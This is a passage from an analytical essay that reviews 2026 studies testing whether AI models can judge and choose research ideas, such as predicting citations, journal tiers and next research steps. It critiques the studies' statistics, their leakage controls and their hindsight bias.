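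In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark results. They trained a small model on 10,619 of these pairs and tested it on the other 869. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. That gap is too large to be due to chance, even if the pairs are far from independent.

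However, the test leaves out pairs whose results differed by less than 0.8 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, a score of 77.1% on its mix of pairs implies a correlation of about 0.59, which corresponds to 70% accuracy on random pairs.

Benchmark results are real outcomes, but they measure only part of research's value. A method can win on a benchmark and never be used again. Both tests also record only which method won, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a huge one. The methods had all appeared in a paper or on a leaderboard, so the tests include few of the failures that a chooser needs to avoid.

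### Predicting citations and journals

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) paired papers matched by field and date, where one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained models to identify the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. In their best-known comparison, a trained model with 30 billion parameters was right on 82.7% of 1,000 pairs, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. That difference of 1.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

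The trained model did equally well on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after its training period, scoring 83.1%. This is good evidence that it learned something general about which papers get cited. But those papers had little time to collect citations, and the large citation gaps within pairs make the task easier. If every pair differed by at least two standard deviations in log citations, a score of 82.7% would correspond to only about 65% on random pairs.

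Abstracts also usually report a project's findings, which nobody knows when choosing the project. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, reduces this problem by having a model extract each paper's core idea without its results. The test then builds a ranking from pairwise choices and reports how well it correlates with a reference ranking.

Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose ideas that the first one would prefer. They report that judges rated its ideas higher in potential impact than those of untrained models. These ratings are still only predictions of impact, and early indicators become less reliable when choosers optimize for them.

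Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations depend partly on a journal's prestige and the authors' networks, so they used journals' publication decisions instead. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers and asked models to predict which tier had published a paper, given only its research question and theory. Random guessing would score 25%.

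In management, the best trained model scored 59.2% on 120 papers, while 11 leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. A majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6%, excluding ties. The best trained model in each of the eight fields scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology).

This is fairly strong evidence that a model can predict journal tiers better than editors, but weaker evidence that it judges ideas better. The model was trained on 4,479 earlier examples labelled with their tiers. If journals in different tiers favour different topics, it could use those patterns without distinguishing good ideas from bad ones. Agreement within the human panels was also barely above chance, and with only about three expert ratings per paper, a majority vote couldn't remove much of the noise in the editors' ratings.

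### Matching what a field did next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write research proposals using only papers published by the end of 2025. They compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas of AI published between January and August 2026. One score measured whether the proposals cited the same literature as the papers, and another measured whether they shared features such as a problem, an approach or a research plan.

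To set a human standard, Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another. The AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. They matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches.

Some of this gap may be due to missing information. The agents couldn't search for anything later than 2025, while someone publishing in August 2026 could have read papers from earlier that year, and several groups may have responded to the same new result.

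It is also unclear how well the idea score measures judgment. In the field of machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched human ideas roughly three times as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026. The older model can't have seen the 2026 papers, so leaked answers don't explain its lead. It might have better taste, or its proposals might match more papers because they are vaguer.

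A more basic objection is that a chooser can't get credit for being ahead of the field, even for proposing a breakthrough that other researchers took up in 2030. Zhong and colleagues tried to address this by having experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper were rated worst, which suggests that most of them were not overlooked opportunities. But if 1% or 2% were exceptional, the average rating would barely change, and the experts might not recognize the exceptional ones anyway.

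### Leaked outcomes

If a model has memorized the published outcomes of some pairs and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is one half plus half the fraction it has memorized. Memorizing one pair in five gives 60%, and memorizing just over half gives 77%.

A cutoff date is the usual protection. *Proof of Time* (2026) limits models to evidence from before a certain date and scores their judgments on later outcomes. Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to be newer than GPT-4.1's training data and limited the search tool to older papers.

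They also tested their system on 35 ideas with unpublished results, and it scored 63.6%. This rules out leaked results, but even 35 independent pairs would leave a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

Mule and colleagues made sure no idea was in both the training set and the test set, but the two sets cover the same years. A model could therefore learn which kinds of method were working best in those years, which someone choosing between ideas then would not yet know. To check for this, they built a second test of 705 pairs from other fields, based on papers from 2024 onwards.

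Even with a cutoff date, a model could do well by always choosing the newer idea. When a paper compares a new method with older ones, the new one has usually won, since researchers might not have published it otherwise. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, so this shortcut doesn't seem to explain its results. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also didn't make the system more likely to choose them.

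### Judging the next step with hindsight

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a test of much smaller choices. The company examined sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and selected 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track.

Anthropic showed models a researcher's session only up to a certain point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

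Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so 50% is the wrong standard for judging the 64%. This is true even though 64% is significantly above 50% if the moments are independent. A model exactly as good as the researcher, choosing independently, would win 87.5% of the time against the worst quarter of the researcher's choices and 12.5% against the best quarter.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. In a footnote, it reports running the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

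We can combine the two results to estimate how a model would do at ordinary moments. Suppose the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, and a fraction f of moments are like the first set and the rest like the second. The model would then win 0.64f + 0.20(1 − f) of the time, which exceeds 50% only if f is above about 68%. If half of all moments were detours, it would win 42% of the time.

Hindsight also makes the comparison uneven, because the judge had evidence of where the researcher's choice led, but nobody tried the model's suggestion. A suggestion that would have caused a longer detour could look better than a choice that visibly failed. The judge is also a Claude model, so it may rate suggestions like its own more highly. The low win rate in the second set shows that it doesn't always pick the models' suggestions, but a mild bias could easily go unnoticed.

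The test is more useful for comparing models with one another, since they all face the same moments. But the rise from 51% to 64% is a difference of only about 17 moments, which is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison. A fairer test of models against researchers would select moments at random, flip a coin to decide whose suggestion to follow, and score the results without revealing whose suggestion was followed.

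### From quick choices to slow ones

*TasteVal* avoids the problem of untried suggestions by having an AI agent run the experiments each model proposes. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time models and human experts needed to reach the same result on a fixed problem. They recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37.

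This is good evidence of skill at choosing experiments, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because there are only eight tasks, and a model's efficiency often differs between them by a factor of ten or more. Repeating the same tasks more times would therefore do little to narrow the range.

The skill may depend on quick feedback. Scoring a result in *TasteVal* typically takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the human experts had been able to see their scores.

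Skill at designing studies and skill at choosing questions may develop separately. Hall and Myers asked 19 models for proposals in political science and had graders compare them blind with condensed versions of papers by the political economist James Snyder. Nearly all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's papers on research design, but they mostly did worse on the value of the question. The finding about question value is less reliable because of the disagreement among human graders mentioned earlier.

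*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared human and AI ideas by carrying them out. AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve their results.

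Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training, so the agents could try a method, see its score and adjust. Someone can do well under those conditions without being good at choosing in advance. A researcher has much less opportunity to correct a choice when its results take ten years to appear.

A quick test could be very useful even if skill carried over only partly. Suppose skill at quick choices has a correlation of c with skill at slow ones. A perfect measure of quick-choice skill would explain only c² of the variance in slow-choice skill, and more quick choices couldn't raise that limit. The table shows how long a record of slow choices would be as informative as that perfect measure, using the earlier skill share of 0.0025.

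| Correlation between quick and slow skill | Variance in slow skill explained | Equivalent record of slow picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 17 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 133 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 710 |

A scientist who starts two projects a year would need more than 66 years to make 133 picks, so at a correlation of 0.5, a good quick test would reveal more about that scientist's judgment than a career's worth of picks.

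But nobody knows how strongly scores on quick tests correlate with skill at choosing projects that are slow to pay off, and measuring this requires records of such choices. If the correlation is 0.5 and each chooser has made 100 slow picks, luck in those records would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.22, which takes about 150 choosers to detect. Having them all rank a shared pool would reduce the number of projects needed, but not the wait for payoffs.

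A correlation measured among people might not hold for AI models, and it could weaken as developers train models to do well on quick tests. Baig and colleagues expect developers to build tests of easily verified research and optimize models for them by default.
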